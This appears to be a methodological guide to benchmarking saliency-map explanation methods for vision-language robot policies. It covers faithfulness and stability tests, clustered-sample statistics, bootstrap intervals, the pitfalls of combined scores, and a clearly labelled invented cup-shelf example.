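1. Before making any maps, choose the number to explain, the frames and the noise draws, and use them for every method. For an arm, the number could be how many millimetres the gripper's position after the eight executed actions shifts when part of the image changes. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) makes a similar choice for navigation, where its version of ISS measures how far the agent's path diverges in position and heading.
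2. Scramble the policy's weights and exclude any method whose maps ignore part of the network. This would remove both of the encoder baselines. Attention times gradient, taken where the images and instruction meet, is a better rival for ISS.
3. Divide the episodes into two sets, preferably with different tasks in each, and tune every method on the first set only. For ISS, a sensible aim is that two maps of the same frame agree after subtracting their averages. Dividing each cell's total by the number of masks that covered it, as the navigation study does, also removes some noise.
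4. On the second set, hide the top 10% of each map and subtract the effect of random masks with the same area and similar shapes. Use replacements that none of the methods use. If ISS blurs and Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, the test could use inpainting and average colours.
5. On the same frames, make small changes to the lighting and add mild sensor noise. Keep the pairs in which the action stays the same, report how many remain, and correlate the maps after subtracting their averages.
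6. Put control maps through both tests, including an edge detector and a template made from each method's average map.
7. Calculate the differences between methods on each frame, then resample whole episodes to get the intervals.
8. Report faithfulness and stability separately, and run full rollouts before making any claim about task success.

The evaluator should write down the test settings before seeing any results, because another reasonable choice of settings can change which method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* with three methods for explaining image classifiers: the plain gradient, an approximation of Shapley values, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. On handwritten digits, the gradient had the best deletion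 score when random noise replaced the hidden pixels, but LRP did when blur replaced them.

They then tried 18 combinations of the replacement for hidden pixels, the number of pixels hidden at each step, and whether to rescale the maps. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first using only settings that researchers commonly use. Someone could unintentionally produce a misleading ranking by trying a few settings and keeping the one that seemed to work.

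Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder to favour one method. But average ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are, and adding or removing a method can change them. It is better to publish the score for every setting as well.

The choice of replacement may matter less when the inputs are large. *IMPACT-VLA* scored whole cameras and other complete inputs by replacing them with average values, grey, blur or noise. The resulting rankings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, which is fairly good agreement, but two similar methods could still swap ranks.

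The same study shows how to use fresh data to check selected results, some of which may look strong only by chance. It searched for pairs of inputs that depended on each other, picked the strongest, and measured them again in 32 new contexts per pair. Pairs whose inputs seemed to reinforce each other held up well, with an average interaction of 0.182 (95% interval 0.136 to 0.226). Pairs that seemed redundant also held up on average, but individual pairs were less consistent.

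### Many frames, few independent results

Frames from one episode resemble each other, so 4,000 frames contain much less information than the number suggests. If an evaluator takes m frames from each of n episodes, and the scores of two frames from the same episode have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent frames is:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 40 episodes of 100 frames, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same episode, the effective sample size is 4,000 / 50.5, or about 79. An evaluator who treats all 4,000 frames as independent will get intervals about seven times too narrow.

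Taking more than ten frames from each episode hardly helps. With 40 episodes, ten frames from each are equivalent to 73 independent frames, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 80. Doubling the episodes to 80, with ten frames from each, gives the equivalent of 145 independent frames. At 5.18 seconds per map, making ISS maps would take about 35 minutes for 400 frames and almost six hours for 4,000.

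The faithfulness test is also quick to run at this size. Three methods and two control maps, each with ten matched random masks, would require 56 runs of the policy per frame, including one on the original image. With one kind of replacement, 400 frames would take about half an hour.

To calculate an interval, the evaluator draws 40 episodes at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames from each one. The evaluator then computes the difference between two methods and repeats all of this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. This method, called the bootstrap, doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between frames.

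The comparison has to use the same episodes for both methods, because some episodes are easier to explain than others. For example, suppose the effect of hiding each method's top region has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres across episodes, and the two methods' effects have a correlation of 0.55. With 40 episodes, the margin of error on the difference between the methods is 2.9 millimetres. Ignoring the pairing would raise it to 4.4 millimetres.

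*IMPACT-VLA* reports an interval of 0.746 to 0.861 for its own deletion score, and 0.548 to 0.777 for ranking inputs by the immediate change in the action. The interval for the paired difference excluded zero, which is evidence that the difference was not due to chance, even though the two separate intervals overlap.

*IMPACT-VLA* resampled tasks instead of episodes, which is the right choice for a claim about new tasks. Resampling episodes supports only a claim about more runs of the same tasks. If the 40 episodes come from four tasks, no resampling method can reliably estimate how the result would vary across other tasks.

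### Why one overall score is misleading

Two very different maps can have the same overall score. Some studies combine their measures with a harmonic mean, which for scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b). A map that scores 0.28 for both faithfulness and matching the relevant objects has a harmonic mean of 0.28, and so does a map that scores 0.18 for faithfulness and 0.63 for matching. The second map looks much more convincing, but hiding its top region affects the policy far less.

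The overall score can also rank methods in the opposite order from their faithfulness. In the navigation study by Yao and colleagues, TAM was slightly more faithful than DEX-AR, another method for vision-language models, on both datasets. But on R2R, TAM scored lower on matching the relevant objects (7.13 against 9.12), so its overall score was also lower (9.65 against 11.21).

The harmonic mean has one advantage over a simple average, which is that one very low score keeps the total low, as in SARFA. A fixed template with a faithfulness of 0 and a stability of 1 has a harmonic mean of 0, but its simple average is 0.5, higher than the 0.45 of a useful map with scores of 0.3 and 0.6. The formula stops making sense when a score is negative, as faithfulness can be when a map does worse than random masks. With a faithfulness of −0.1, the harmonic mean is −0.4 if the other score is 0.2 and −2.2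 if it is 0.11.

### An invented example

Suppose a team wants saliency maps for reviewing recordings of a robot that puts cups on a shelf. They follow the procedure above with 40 test episodes and three methods, all of which depend on the whole policy. They measure faithfulness as how many more millimetres the gripper's position shifts when they hide the 10% of the image the map ranks highest than when they hide random regions. They measure stability as the correlation between maps before and after a small change in the image.

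Before the test, the team decides that a method is faithful enough if the whole interval for its lead over the template is above 3 millimetres. They will use the most stable method that meets this standard. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Map | Faithfulness (mm) | Lead over the template (mm) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS, average subtracted | 14 | 9 (6 to 12) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.69) |
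| Attention times gradient | 12 | 7 (4 to 10) | 0.78 (0.72 to 0.84) |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 1 (−2 to 4) | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) |
| Template | 5 | – | 1.00 |
| Edge detector | 3 | −2 (−5 to 1) | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.96) |

Integrated Gradients has the most stable maps of the three methods, but the team rejects it because the template does almost as well on faithfulness. The Integrated Gradients maps are also no more stable than the edge detector's.

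ISS and attention times gradient both meet the standard. The paired difference in faithfulness is 2 millimetres in favour of ISS, with an interval of −1 to 5, so the test doesn't show that either is more faithful. Attention times gradient is more stable by 0.16, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.23. The team therefore chooses attention times gradient, which also needs only one forward and one backward pass per map.

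Averaging the ranks would have hidden this result, because all three methods have an average rank of 2. ISS ranks first for faithfulness and third for stability, attention times gradient ranks second for both, and Integrated Gradients ranks third for faithfulness and first for stability.

The decision applies only to this policy, these tasks and the replacements used in the test. If ISS had done better with inpainting and attention times gradient had done better with average colours, the team would have had to decide which replacement better matched the changes they cared about, or use both maps. They still have to move the cup and run the robot before claiming that it reaches for the cup because it sees it.
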